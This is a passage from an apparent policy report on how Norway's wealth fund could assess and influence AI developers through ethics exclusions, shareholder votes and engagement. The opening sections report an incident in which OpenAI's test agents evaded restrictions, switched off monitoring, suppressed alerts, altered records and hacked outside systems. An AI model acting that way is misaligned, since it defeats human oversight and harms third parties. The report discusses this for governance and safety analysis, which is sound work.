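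California's investigators had an advantage because they could use a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI told them of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, someone who had read everything OpenAI published would have known of only about a third of them. OpenAI may have counted differently in public, and no court has examined the claim yet.

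### Would it happen again?

The Council would have to judge whether the risk of another incident was unacceptable. OpenAI ran the tests itself, so it would be directly responsible.

There are good reasons to expect another loss of control. OpenAI missed warnings for weeks. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions, so the behaviour was not just a fluke of one test. According to Boone's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

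OpenAI can answer that it has changed a lot since July. It delayed training runs and the release of a new model, and it says it has improved its monitoring. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents, as it stood on or before 21 July, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

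A rough calculation shows why that verification matters. Suppose one in 80 losses of control leads to a serious break-in at another company. If OpenAI had 80 more losses of control, the chance of at least one more serious break-in would be about 63 percent. If better safeguards cut the number to 20, the chance would fall to about 22 percent. The true rates are unknown, but the Council's conclusion would depend heavily on whether the fixes work, which no outsider has confirmed.

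The Council would also have to decide how serious the next incident might be. The draft criterion requires a risk of mass casualties or something similar, and the known damage at Hugging Face, which involved five datasets, was very far from that. Agents that broke into a hospital or a power company by the same means could do much more harm, but we cannot tell from the July incident how likely they are to try.

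On this evidence, the Council could reasonably find that OpenAI was likely to lose control of agents again, but it could not yet show an unacceptable risk of mass casualties. It would also be hard to prove that OpenAI was much worse than its rivals, because Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. Under the old rules, observation would have been the natural choice for a company the fund owned directly.

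### Did Microsoft contribute?

The fund's most obvious link to OpenAI is Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of OpenAI after its reorganisation in October 2025. Microsoft has also supplied OpenAI with computing power and has rights to use its models. These ties make Microsoft closer to OpenAI than an ordinary shareholder, but the Council would need to show that Microsoft was linked to the unsafe testing itself.

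In the Mestad committee's hydropower example, one bank finances a particular dam and another lends the owner money for general use. Microsoft is somewhere between the two. It invested in OpenAI as a whole, but knew that OpenAI would spend the money on building powerful models. However, Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, and neither OpenAI's account nor METR's investigation shows that it knew about the warnings in May and June. California did not name Microsoft as a defendant. The case that Microsoft contributed to the July incident is therefore weak.

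The case would be stronger if there were another similar incident. Since August 2026 Microsoft has been able to read how OpenAI lost control of its agents, so it could hardly call another incident unforeseeable. The Council could ask whether Microsoft had demanded proof of the fixes, or attached conditions to new money or computing power. If Microsoft had done nothing, that would count against it. But its agreements with OpenAI are largely private, so an outsider might not be able to tell what Microsoft had asked for.

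### An AI company compared with a shoe factory

When the Council's investigators inspect a shoe factory, they can see blocked fire exits and ask workers about their pay. They would learn very little by walking around an AI company's offices, because the evidence is in computer records that only the company can open. An inspector may also need weeks of help from the company's staff to understand those records. METR's visits to OpenAI and Anthropic were useful because both companies gave it data as well as office space.

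Factories also change more slowly than AI systems. If an inspector finds locked fire doors in March, a report in September will probably still be relevant. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July, and OpenAI said it had already patched some of the weaknesses by the time people read about them. METR acknowledged, in proposals reported by The Decoder, that a thorough investigation of one incident could take weeks or months. The Council exchanged letters with Cognyte for almost a year. At that pace, it would often be judging a model that the developer had already replaced.

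AI safety tests are less independent than factory inspections because developers run many of them, and outsiders usually need the developer's computers, data and permission to run the rest. A factory owner can also hide problems before an announced visit, but AI systems can tamper with the evidence themselves. For example, OpenAI's agents altered some of the records that investigators later had to rely on.

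Defenders of the Council can reply that it already assesses things it cannot observe directly. It has no access to a bank's transactions, yet it assessed Toronto-Dominion Bank's controls against money laundering using the authorities' findings and the bank's own admissions and plans for improvement. An AI developer's safeguards are also internal controls, so the Council could ask who receives an alarm, who can stop a test and what happens to staff who stop one.

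This reply answers the objection that AI is too technical for an ethics council. But American authorities had used legal powers to investigate Toronto-Dominion for years before the Council took up the case, and the bank had pleaded guilty and accepted independent monitoring. In an essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares evaluators placed inside AI companies with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. However, an AI company can remove its evaluators, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors. If California wins its case, or the European Commission publishes a decision against a developer, the Council will have evidence closer to what it had on Toronto-Dominion.

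Meanwhile, the council could ask developers for the same evidence of their practices that it requests from other companies, and for whatever they had shown METR. Anthropic might reasonably refuse to share its forecasts, but OpenAI would find it harder to explain why an owner could not see a list of the 80 incidents it had already described to California.

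## What can the fund achieve as a shareholder in AI developers?

The Council can only ask an AI company for information, whereas NBIM can use the fund's shares to influence it. The results depend on which companies the fund invests in, who controls the votes there and what NBIM asks for.

### Which developers does the fund own?

The table shows the fund's five main AI holdings. The values are Norges Bank Investment Management's figures for 30 June 2026. The stakes in Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft come from Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026), and those in Amazon and Meta are estimates from the share counts in Equibles' *NORGES BANK*.

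| Company | Fund's stake | Value in billion kroner | Role in frontier AI | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.28% | 612 | Makes the chips | One per share |
| Alphabet | 1.17% | 499 | Trains Google's models | Founders hold a majority |
| Microsoft | 1.27% | 347 | Part-owner of OpenAI; trains its own models | One per share |
| Amazon | About 1.3% (end of 2025) | 315 | Part-owner of Anthropic; trains its own models | One per share |
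| Meta | About 1.3% (end of 2025) | 169 | Trains its own models | Founder holds a majority |

The fund therefore has a direct stake in Google, but its stake in OpenAI is mainly indirect, through Microsoft. Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI, which gives the fund an indirect interest of roughly 0.3 percent and no vote at OpenAI.

The fund's mandate generally confines it to listed shares. It may buy into an unlisted company only if the company's board has said it intends to seek a listing. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had filed to go public by June 2026, and Anthropic filed on 26 October, so both meet this condition. The fund cannot invest directly in OpenAI while the company remains private and its board has announced no plan to list.

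Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) invests in most listed companies that enter its benchmark index, but it first checks them for serious governance and sustainability risks. In its report on responsible investment in 2025, NBIM states that it analysed 423 entrants that year and did not invest in 17. It also screens companies that are about to go public. This is probably the best time for a large investor to ask an AI developer hard questions, because the company wants buyers and the fund has not yet bought shares.

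### Shares with extra votes

Most large companies give each share one vote. Under a dual-class structure, some shares carry more votes, so founders can sell most of their company and still control it. Founders argue this lets them plan for the long term without giving in to impatient investors. NBIM thinks voting rights should match the money invested, and that any exception should have a time limit.

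Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten and its Class C shares none. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's official filings, calculates that Class B makes up 6.9 percent of the shares and 58.9 percent of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together hold 52.7 percent of the votes.

At the end of 2025 the fund had 97.6 million Class A shares. Alphabet had 14,181 million votes in total when it drew up the list of voters for its 2026 meeting, so the fund's voting power was about:

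97.6 million ÷ 14,181 million = 0.69 percent

The fund also had 57.7 million Class C shares, according to HoldingsIntel's *NORGES BANK's holdings in ALPHABET INC*. Altogether it owned about 1.3 percent of Alphabet but had about half that percentage of the votes.

Its voting power has probably fallen since then. By mid-2026 it held 1.17 percent of the company, or about 142 million shares, of which 74.8 million were non-voting Class C shares. The remaining shares, roughly 67 million, carried just under 0.5 percent of all votes. NBIM also lends out some of the fund's shares for a fee and cannot vote with those, although it always keeps some back.

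Even if every owner of Class A shares in Alphabet voted with NBIM, they would have only 41.1 percent of the votes, and no proposal can pass unless the founders allow it.

Anthropic's structure leaves public shareholders with even less say. Fortune reported in October 2026 that, under the company's filing, a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most directors. The seven co-founders hold that share through a joint company. If the fund had 1.5 percent of the remaining votes, its share of the total would be:

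1.5 percent × 49.9 percent = 0.75 percent

This figure overstates the fund's influence, because the founders win any vote on which they agree, whether the fund has 0.75 percent or 40 percent. The founders lose this control once the joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not shareholders, elects most of Anthropic's directors. NBIM could not outvote the trustees, but it could try to persuade them. The trustees cannot directly hold Anthropic stock, so they have less reason than shareholders to put profit before safety.

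Founder control can sometimes help safety. It weakens investors who want more caution, but it also weakens those who want a dangerous model released sooner because a rival has just released one, and the second group may well be larger. The structure protects careful founders from that pressure, but it also means that nobody outside can correct them if they stop being careful.

### What NBIM asks of AI companies

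In NBIM's view on responsible AI, published in 2023, chief executive Tangen and chief governance and compliance officer Smith Ihenacho hold a company's board accountable for how the company develops and uses AI. They write that the board should have enough expertise to weigh the competitive pressure to use new technology against the risks to people and society.

They also want companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and how the systems fit human values and intentions. Companies should give auditors, regulators or other trusted outsiders the information they need to check this. Systems that pose particularly severe risks should have extra controls, and outsiders should verify both the systems and the company's risk management.

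NBIM supports regulation too. It expects its investments to benefit from comprehensive rules on AI, clear safety standards and certainty about who is liable for harm. This argument is financial, since an investor that owns part of nearly every listed company will lose money on its other holdings in an AI disaster, even if the developer responsible earned a good profit first.

The statement is surprisingly good as a policy on AI safety. It includes independent verification, which was missing when OpenAI said it had fixed its monitoring, and additional controls for severe risks, which are the core of any safety framework. But it sets no minimum for the tests or controls, and no consequence for a company that ignores it. It also does not mention theft of model weights, unless "security" covers it.

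It is hard to tell how often NBIM has raised these points with developers, because its table of meeting topics has no row for AI. In 2025 it held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies. The table lists 863 meetings about capital management, 422 about climate change, 84 about human rights and 16 about data privacy. Some conversations about AI may be counted under other topics. NBIM also regularly meets the boards of its largest holdings, so AI has probably come up there.

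There is even less evidence of NBIM's support for regulation. It answered 34 public consultations in 2025, which it says concerned company reporting, governance, shareholder rights, and climate and nature disclosure. It does not lobby members of parliament or foreign governments. The report contains much more about NBIM's own use of AI, for example to search for signs of forced labour or fraud in companies the fund has just invested in.

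### Proposal 11 at Alphabet

Votes are easier to follow than meetings because NBIM publishes how it will vote five days in advance. Its most prominent recent vote on an AI developer was at Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026.

Zevin Asset Management (2026), an American investment firm, urged shareholders to support Proposal 11. The proposal asked Alphabet to report on the risks from gaps in its policies, controls and oversight of the data that customers and users process through Google's services and cloud. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the report was to assess whether those gaps could help governments with "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting". It was also to recommend ways to reduce the risk.

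The proposal's main example was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The proposal's supporters asked whether Google can see what a government does with its cloud and AI tools, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. According to the proposal's text, published by the UN-backed investor network PRI, Google had accepted contract terms that limit its ability to restrict what governments do with its cloud. The investors also became more worried in 2025, when Alphabet dropped its pledge not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance technology.

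More than 40 investors backed the proposal. Together they managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion in Alphabet shares. The group had asked to meet with management after Alphabet opposed the proposal. Alphabet's board replied that the company already had several layers of privacy protection and published a good deal about them.

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) then announced that it would vote for Proposal 11, against the board's advice. NBIM's holding was more than twenty times as large as the coalition's combined holding. It explained its vote by citing its general policy of considering reasonable disclosure requests when a company does not publish what an investor needs.

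The proposal got 6.01 percent of the vote. The founders' shares account for much of that result, but not all of it. Alphabet does not publish results by share class, but if every Class B share voted against the proposal, support among the remaining votes was about 18.5 percent.

NBIM was probably one of the proposal's largest supporters. If the fund voted all its Class A shares, it cast between 67 and 98 million of the 744 million votes in favour, or roughly one in ten. The proposal received 6 percent of the vote even though the world's largest sovereign wealth fund and more than 40 other investors supported it.

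Alphabet was not obliged to respond. On 11 June it filed the official vote totals. The analysis of the meeting, published in late August, found that only one of the ten shareholder proposals, Proposal 12 on board oversight of AI, could be said to have influenced the company. Alphabet had set up a new risk committee months before that vote. Proposal 11 did clear the 5 percent of the vote that American rules require for shareholders to resubmit a proposal after its first vote.

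Proposal 11 also dealt with only part of AI safety. It concerned how governments use Google's products against people, an issue the fund's human rights criterion already covers reasonably well. It would not have revealed whether Google properly tests its models' ability to help people make biological weapons, or how well it guards the models' weights.

### Do the votes match the policy?

The table shows how NBIM voted on the proposals most closely related to AI safety at four developers and at Palantir, an American company that sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence services.

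| Meeting | What the proposal asked for | NBIM's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | An outside assessment of how the board oversees AI's risks to human rights | Against |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on operating in countries with serious human rights problems | For |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | An assessment of the company's checks against human rights abuses | Against |
| Meta, 2026 | A report on the company's checks against human rights abuses | For |
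| Meta, 2026 | An assessment of data protection in its AI chatbots | For |
| Palantir, June 2026 | An outside assessment of its checks against human rights abuses | For |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Proposal 12: a duty to oversee AI in the audit committee's charter | Against |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Proposal 13: an outside assessment of its work against AI-generated misinformation | For |

Some of these votes are hard to reconcile with the 2023 statement. NBIM wants boards to be accountable for AI and outsiders to verify companies' safeguards, yet at Amazon it opposed an outside assessment of the board's oversight. At Alphabet it opposed Proposal 12, which would have written AI into a board committee's duties. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* presents a case for the proposal that is very close to NBIM's own reasoning: a formal duty would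 assure shareholders that the board was watching these risks and could prevent costly lawsuits.

NBIM can defend both votes. It opposes proposals where the company "does not appear to have significant gaps", and Alphabet already had its new Risk and Compliance Committee. A board can also oversee AI well without naming it in the audit committee's charter. But the new committee had met only once in 2025, so NBIM was relying on a committee with almost no record.

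The two votes at Microsoft are harder to reconcile. Both proposals followed concerns that governments were using Microsoft's technology against civilians. Fouche and Adomaitis reported for Reuters that NBIM voted for the proposal for a report on risky countries. According to Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*, it sided with Microsoft on the other proposal, which followed reports that the Israeli military had used the company's products for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Other shareholders supported the two proposals about equally. GeekWire reported that the first got more than 27 percent of the vote and the second more than 26 percent.

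Six months later, NBIM supported proposals at Meta and Palantir similar to the one it had rejected at Microsoft. It may have had good reasons, since Palantir probably discloses less than Microsoft. It may also have changed its mind because of public pressure. ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes the fund as increasingly political and notes that Amnesty and several parties had criticised its investment in Palantir.

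Nobody outside NBIM can tell which explanation is right, because its published rationales are standard texts. The paragraph explaining its support for Proposal 11 appears word for word beside its votes at Meta and Microsoft, and *Vår stemmegivning*, NBIM's online voting record, repeats it for Palantir. A second standard paragraph explains the votes against the assessments at Microsoft and Amazon. NBIM says it aims to be consistent but may vote differently as companies and standards change. That is reasonable, but a reader needs to know what differed.

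NBIM has also become more reluctant to support shareholder proposals in general. It backed 23 percent of those on sustainability in 2025, down from 34 percent in 2024, according to IPE. NBIM attributes the drop to worse proposals. Many do contain odd requests, but *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025) found that AI proposals get more support from investors than those on other environmental, social and governance themes. Investors still differ greatly in how they vote on AI proposals, according to the same paper.

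A vote against a director would be a stronger signal than a vote for a report. In 2025 NBIM voted against at least one director at 35 companies with heightened sustainability risks, mostly over the environment. It has not voted against a director of an AI developer over AI. At Alphabet it supported all ten directors in 2026. At Meta it withheld support from one because he had too many other commitments, and at Microsoft it opposed Satya Nadella because he is both chair and chief executive.

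The proposals that other shareholders put on the ballot are part of the problem. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* describes a single ballot with proposals on topics ranging from visa policy and climate goals to child safety and hate speech. No proposal at the 2026 meetings of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon covered tests for dangerous capabilities, the theft of model weights or agents that escape control. NBIM could file such a proposal itself. A request for independent verification of a developer's safety framework would follow directly from the 2023 statement.

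Microsoft would be a good place to start. It has no controlling founder, so a shareholder proposal can win there, and proposals that management opposed have already received more than a quarter of the votes. NBIM could use a proposal to ask what conditions Microsoft attaches to its support for OpenAI.

### New Zealand and Sweden

Two other groups of public investors have tried to influence technology companies by working together.

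On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. The country's sovereign wealth fund, the NZ Super Fund, and other state-owned investors then led a campaign for Facebook, Alphabet and Twitter to stop people from livestreaming and sharing such material. More than 100 investors from around the world joined.

Facebook later changed the charter of its board's audit and risk committee to cover content that breaks the company's rules, and the campaign counted this as a success. Mark Zuckerberg controlled Facebook's votes, so the investors could not have forced the change. This is decent evidence that persuasion can work at a founder-controlled company. It is also rather awkward for NBIM, which voted against Proposal 12, which called for a similar change at Alphabet.

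The campaign's effect on safety is less clear. Governments were also pressing the companies, and in May 2019 New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments against terrorist content online. The companies may have acted mainly because they feared new laws. In May 2022 another gunman livestreamed an attack in Buffalo, New York, on Twitch, an Amazon-owned platform that the campaign had not targeted. Twitch cut the stream within two minutes, a much faster response than in 2019, but not fast enough to stop copies from spreading on other platforms.

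Four of Sweden's state pension funds, known as the AP Funds, set up a joint Council on Ethics in 2007. Unlike its Norwegian namesake, it talks to companies itself and tries to get them to improve. If that fails, it can recommend that the funds sell their shares. The council and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published *Tech Giants and Human Rights* (2020), which sets out what investors expect of large technology companies. The council has used those expectations in talks with the companies.

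An advantage of the Swedish model is that the same people can assess a company, tell it what is wrong and judge whether it has fixed the problem. In Norway, the Council knows most about the misconduct, but NBIM conducts the dialogue. But someone who has spent years on a dialogue may not want to admit that it has failed. The Swedish work has also so far produced better evidence of what investors expect from technology companies than of what the companies have changed because of it.

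NBIM could adopt only some of this. It may join other investors to share its views, but it does not coordinate its votes with them. Instead, it publishes its votes early and hopes that others follow. It is uncertain whether they do, and NBIM is funding research by two universities to find out.

### Does engagement change companies?

The best evidence that NBIM's dialogues work comes from those on climate change. NBIM looked at 59 companies that it had urged to adopt net zero targets. It compared them with companies it had not approached, matched by industry, size and emissions, and with high emitters just below its threshold for starting a dialogue. About 17 percent of the 59 companies adopted science-based targets, a higher share than in either comparison group.

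This is more careful than counting successes. The second comparison group is particularly good because companies just below a threshold should differ little from those just above it. But 17 percent of 59 is only about ten companies, so a few decisions either way could change the result. NBIM was also evaluating its own work. Finally, setting a target doesn't guarantee that a company will meet it. By this measure, a developer that published a better safety framework after talking to NBIM would count as a success even if it never followed the framework.

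A survey of the fund's companies by researchers at the University of Zürich gives some further support. Among companies that investors had approached about nature, over half reported that this had influenced their strategy and operations. The true proportion is probably lower, because companies have a reason to tell a large shareholder that they listen to it.

NBIM has had some success in changing the rules that many companies follow. For three years it worked with other asset managers to promote simpler share awards that American chief executives would have to keep for longer. In 2025 Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, changed its policy to favour such awards. NBIM could similarly try to persuade voting advisers to expect independent safety testing from AI developers. Such a change would affect every listed developer and would not depend on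 the fund's own few votes.

In another case, engagement lasted more than a decade. In 2013 the Ministry of Finance asked Norges Bank to raise oil spills in the Niger Delta with Shell and Eni. The dialogue with Shell ended in 2025, after the company had sold its onshore business in Nigeria. NBIM may have achieved something in those years, but the sale did not clean up the oil. Over a period that long, a frontier developer would release dozens of models.

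It helps to ask for something specific. NBIM has three written aims for Rio Tinto and South32's mine in the Brazilian Amazon: a recognised environmental standard, better protection of nature and more openness about results. It visited the mine in 2025 and met the companies several times. Under a similar plan, NBIM might ask Alphabet for outside testing before each major release, a public list of serious incidents and a named board committee that can stop a launch. NBIM could report after two years which of these Alphabet had put in place.

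Critics of the fund's voting are therefore right about its consistency, but engagement can still be useful. The Facebook case suggests that a board will sometimes make a change it could easily have refused, especially if the change costs little and the public is watching. A developer might agree to publish more about its tests for the same reasons. It probably wouldn't delay a profitable model for six months, because a shareholder with half a percent of the votes has little to offer in return.

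Shareholders can raise a rejected request again. After Microsoft's shareholders voted down a proposal on the company's human rights checks in December 2025, IPJC (2026), a faith-based group in Seattle, drew up another. The group argues that serious misuse by customers shows the checks do not work, and that Microsoft has since confirmed some of The Guardian's claims about the use of its cloud. NBIM could change its vote without embarrassment, because it now has evidence that it lacked the first time.

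If a company still refuses, NBIM needs another way to respond. The Council recommended excluding the French companies Bolloré and Compagnie de l'Odet because of sexual violence, harassment and labour abuses, but in 2024 Norges Bank chose dialogue instead. The dialogue failed, and the bank excluded both companies in 2025. The interim guidelines would not have allowed it to exclude them.

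## What does exclusion do to a company?

When the fund excludes a company, the company loses no money directly, because NBIM sells its shares to other investors. Any effect is indirect. The company may have to pay more for new capital because fewer investors want its shares. Other investors may copy the decision. Public criticism may also reach people the company depends on, such as its managers, staff, customers and lawmakers.

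### The cost of capital

A company's cost of capital is the return its investors expect, so a new project is worth funding only if it is expected to earn at least that much. When one investor sells, the share price has to fall a little to attract a buyer, who can then expect a higher return on each dollar. If the cost of capital rises enough, the company will drop its least profitable projects and grow more slowly.

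Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how large this effect is. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) give the formula in a set of slides:

Rise in the cost of capital ≈ P × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

- P is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares compared with a risk-free investment. They use 6 percent.
- V is the shunned companies' share of the stock market's value, 27 percent.
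- γ is the share of investors' money that refuses to hold these companies, 2 percent.
- ρ is the correlation between the returns of the shunned companies and those of the rest, 0.93. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always moved together.

The fraction γ/(1 − γ) measures how much more of the shunned shares the remaining investors have to hold. The last term measures the risk this adds that they cannot offset with their other shares. With these inputs, the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A project that had to earn 8 percent would now have to earn 8.0044 percent.

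Exclusion has a tiny effect on a company's cost of capital because large groups of companies are close substitutes for one another. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton that some investors will hold more of the shunned shares "for almost no inducement". The highest estimates he and Berk found of ethical investors' share of the market (γ) were around 33 percent and came from the ethical investment industry. Even a share that large raises the cost of capital by only about a tenth of a percentage point. They calculate that ethical investors would need more than 80 percent of the market to make a significant difference.

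They also checked the model against an American share index that admits only companies meeting certain social and environmental standards. Joining the index raised a company's share price by about 0.24 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

### What if the fund sold Alphabet?

Berk and van Binsbergen's large group of shunned companies was about as volatile as the whole market, but a single company's shares are usually more volatile. To apply the formula to one company, we therefore have to multiply the result by the variance of the company's returns divided by the variance of the market's returns.

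Suppose that investors with 1.5 percent of Alphabet's shares, slightly more than the fund has, sell them all. Alphabet makes up about 3 percent of the fund's shares, so its share of the world market is probably similar. Suppose also that its returns have a correlation of 0.6 with the rest of the market and that it is twice as volatile, which makes its variance four times as high. These last two numbers are only illustrations. The calculation is then:

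6% × 0.03 × 0.015/0.985 × (1 − 0.6²) × 4 ≈ 0.007%

Alphabet's cost of capital would rise by about 0.7 basis points. If it issued 10 billion dollars of new shares, its investors would expect roughly 700,000 dollars more in returns each year. No company of that size would delay a model over such a sum. The conclusion does not depend much on the guesses, because even with a correlation of zero the rise would be only 1.1 basis points.

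### Where the calculation could fail

The model assumes that the remaining investors care only about risk and return, can buy as many shares as they like and learn nothing from the sale. The last assumption could easily be wrong. If the Council discovered that a developer had hidden serious accidents and the fund published the finding, investors might expect lawsuits or new regulation, and the shares could fall sharply even if the fund sold none.

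The model also works best for existing shares in a large listed company. A young AI developer that has to raise tens of billions of dollars depends more on its investors, who can set conditions before they invest. *A model of strategic sustainable investment* (2024) describes a company that cares only about its financial performance but cuts its emissions to attract investors who want to reduce environmental harm. It has to make the cuts for some time before their money arrives. But the incentive would weaken if the company could also raise money from ordinary commercial investors, and the leading AI developers have many such investors.

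For example, if a developer sold $50 billion of new shares and the fund refused to buy 1.5 percent of them, the developer would have to raise $750 million elsewhere. That would be easy in a popular offering, but if demand were weak or several large funds refused together, the developer might prefer to answer investors' questions about safety.

### What happened to share prices

The fund's own exclusions are a good test of the theory because it announces them and usually explains them. *Corporate Ethical Behaviours and Equity Value* (Atta-Darkua, 2017) studied 116 of them. It estimated how each company's shares would normally have moved around the announcement, given how the wider market moved, and compared this with how they did move.

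Excluded companies' shares lost an average of 1.10 percent, or about 65 million dollars per company, from two days before the announcement to the day itself. Five days later the loss was 1.75 percent, but it disappeared within two working weeks. A similar dip about 20 trading days before the announcement, probably when Norges Bank was selling, also reversed.

Atta-Darkua's ownership data help explain the recovery. For the 53 companies with suitable data, the average holding of pension funds and endowments fell by about 21 percent over the following year, while the total held by institutions fell by only about 1 percent. Index funds and funds that invest mainly for income increased their holdings, so investors who cared less about ethics apparently bought what the others sold.

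Of the 116 exclusions in the sample, 44 were coal companies that Norges Bank announced together in April 2016, so anything else that affected coal shares that week would look like an effect of exclusion. When Atta-Darkua used a method that gave these companies less weight, only the fall up to the day of the announcement remained statistically significant. Her later doctoral thesis, *Three Essays in Asset Management* (2019), also reached a different conclusion about the recovery, finding that the fall did not reverse in the short term.

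*The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2025) uses a longer record, covering 189 companies that the fund excluded between 2005 and 2021. It also finds a fall in share prices on the day of the announcement, but the fall was no longer significant after a week. It finds no lasting fall in the two months before the announcement, when the fund was selling. These results fit the model fairly well.

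Another of their results seems to contradict it. The excluded companies' shares returned about 5 percent a year more than their risk would predict, and the extra return vanished once the fund readmitted a company. If investors demanded that return because the companies were unethical, exclusion would be extremely expensive for a company and give it a strong reason to reform.

But the fund's decisions to exclude these companies probably did not cause their extra return. If exclusion had made the shares permanently less attractive, their prices should have fallen, and they did not. Berle and colleagues also found an extra return of similar size in the two years before exclusion, although it was not statistically significant. More likely, many investors already avoided these companies, or the companies happened to do well in those years.

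### Do other investors follow?

All the larger Norwegian banks and pension funds follow the Council's exclusions, according to Berle and colleagues. It is much harder to tell what investors abroad do, because many do not publish their exclusions and those that do have somewhat different lists. Atta-Darkua's thesis found that when the fund excluded companies for their products, some ethically minded investors also sold their shares in those companies.

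Exclusion would raise a company's cost of capital more if other investors copied the fund, but a very large share of the market would have to do so for the effect to be substantial. If investors with 15 percent of the market also excluded Alphabet, instead of the 1.5 percent in the earlier calculation, Alphabet's cost of capital would rise by only about 0.08 percentage points.

Investors could also start selling because they expected governments to act. *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble if investors' beliefs tip* (2019) models how selling could spread socially among investors and cause fossil fuel shares to collapse once enough of them expected strict climate policy. The model is simplified, with all investors equally rich, and shows only that such a collapse is possible. In its annual report for 2017, Shell warned that divestment campaigns could harm its share price and its access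 to capital (quoted in Gehricke et al., 2023), but companies list many unlikely dangers in such reports.

Excluding a frontier developer might have a similar effect if investors saw it as an early sign of regulation, though a new US or EU law would probably get more of their attention.

### Public condemnation

Atta-Darkua's study includes ten companies that the Council wanted to exclude but the fund kept. When the Council's criticism of them became public, their shares fell about as much as those of companies the fund excluded. This suggests that investors reacted to the accusations rather than to the loss of a shareholder, though ten cases is a small sample.

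Condemnation may matter more to an AI developer than to a mining company, because the developer depends on a small number of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. A detailed public argument that their employer is reckless could trouble them even if the share price did not move. This is speculation, since the studies of share prices did not measure whether staff or customers left. The Council would also have to publish its argument, and under the interim guidelines its new risk assessments are secret.

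The best-known case of public condemnation is Walmart, which the fund excluded in June 2006. The Council's objections included child labour among Walmart's suppliers, discrimination against women, dangerous working conditions and the suppression of unions. The exclusion made headlines, and the American ambassador complained to the Ministry of Finance.

The fund readmitted Walmart in 2019. By then the company had settled the lawsuits over working conditions that the Council had cited, and had introduced certification and audits for its suppliers. Walmart made these changes while remaining in the same business.

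It is much less clear that the exclusion caused Walmart's reforms. Walmart was already under so much pressure in January 2005 that its chief executive published a full-page letter in American newspapers to answer its critics. Workers were suing the company, and Berle and colleagues point out that it may have started checking its suppliers because it feared consumer boycotts. The reforms also took up to thirteen years, and Walmart would presumably have moved faster if exclusion had been the main reason. The Council's criticism probably added a little to pressure that Walmart would have faced anyway.

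### Reform or retreat?

The fund had readmitted 26 (14 percent) of the 189 companies that Berle and colleagues studied. Their paper also describes why exclusions ended for 32 companies, including some later cases. The table sorts these 32 companies by what had changed.

| What changed | Companies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The company stopped making the product, or cut its coal business below the limit | 16 | Thales (cluster munitions), Grupo Carso (tobacco), Drax (coal) |
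| It left the area, sold the operation or closed it | 11 | Kosmos Energy (Western Sahara), Rio Tinto (mine in Indonesia) |
| It kept the business but ran it differently | 3 | Walmart, Precious Shipping, Thoresen Thai Agencies |
| Circumstances outside the company changed | 2 | Dongfeng Motor (the UN lifted sanctions on Myanmar), Atal (North Korean workers left Poland) |

Only three of the 32 companies kept a business but changed how they ran it. Two were the shipping companies, which stopped sending old ships to the beaches of Bangladesh. Atal, a Polish company, might count as a fourth.

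Leaving a business is a good result if the business itself is the problem, as with cluster munitions. It achieves less when the company sells the operation to someone else. The fund no longer owns a share of the damage, but a mine may be just as dirty under its new owner. Microsoft could likewise escape an exclusion over OpenAI by selling its stake, but that would not make OpenAI's tests any safer. An AI safety body would want developers to keep building AI but do it more carefully, which is the rarest outcome in the table.

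Berle and colleagues found that companies excluded for their conduct were more likely to be readmitted than those excluded for their products, which makes sense because it is usually easier for a company to treat its workers better than to stop producing coal. Companies that needed money may also have been keener to return. Of the readmitted companies that were still publicly traded, about 58 percent had issued new shares after their return, while 37 percent of the companies that remained excluded had done so during their exclusion. The first group contains only 19 companies, so this is weak evidence at most.

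Newer research is more favourable to exclusion. Chowdhury, Otchere and Uddin, in *Are exclusions by large public investors effective*, studied 156 companies that the fund excluded up to 2019. After exclusion, the companies' carbon emissions fell, by the researchers' measure, and their investment and research spending rose. The changes were larger after 2015 and in countries where people worry more about the climate. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that exclusion pushes companies to become more responsible.

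These results are encouraging but not conclusive. After the Paris climate agreement of 2015, governments and customers pressed many companies to cut emissions, whether or not Norway owned their shares. And a tobacco or weapons company that cuts its emissions has not dealt with the reason for its exclusion.

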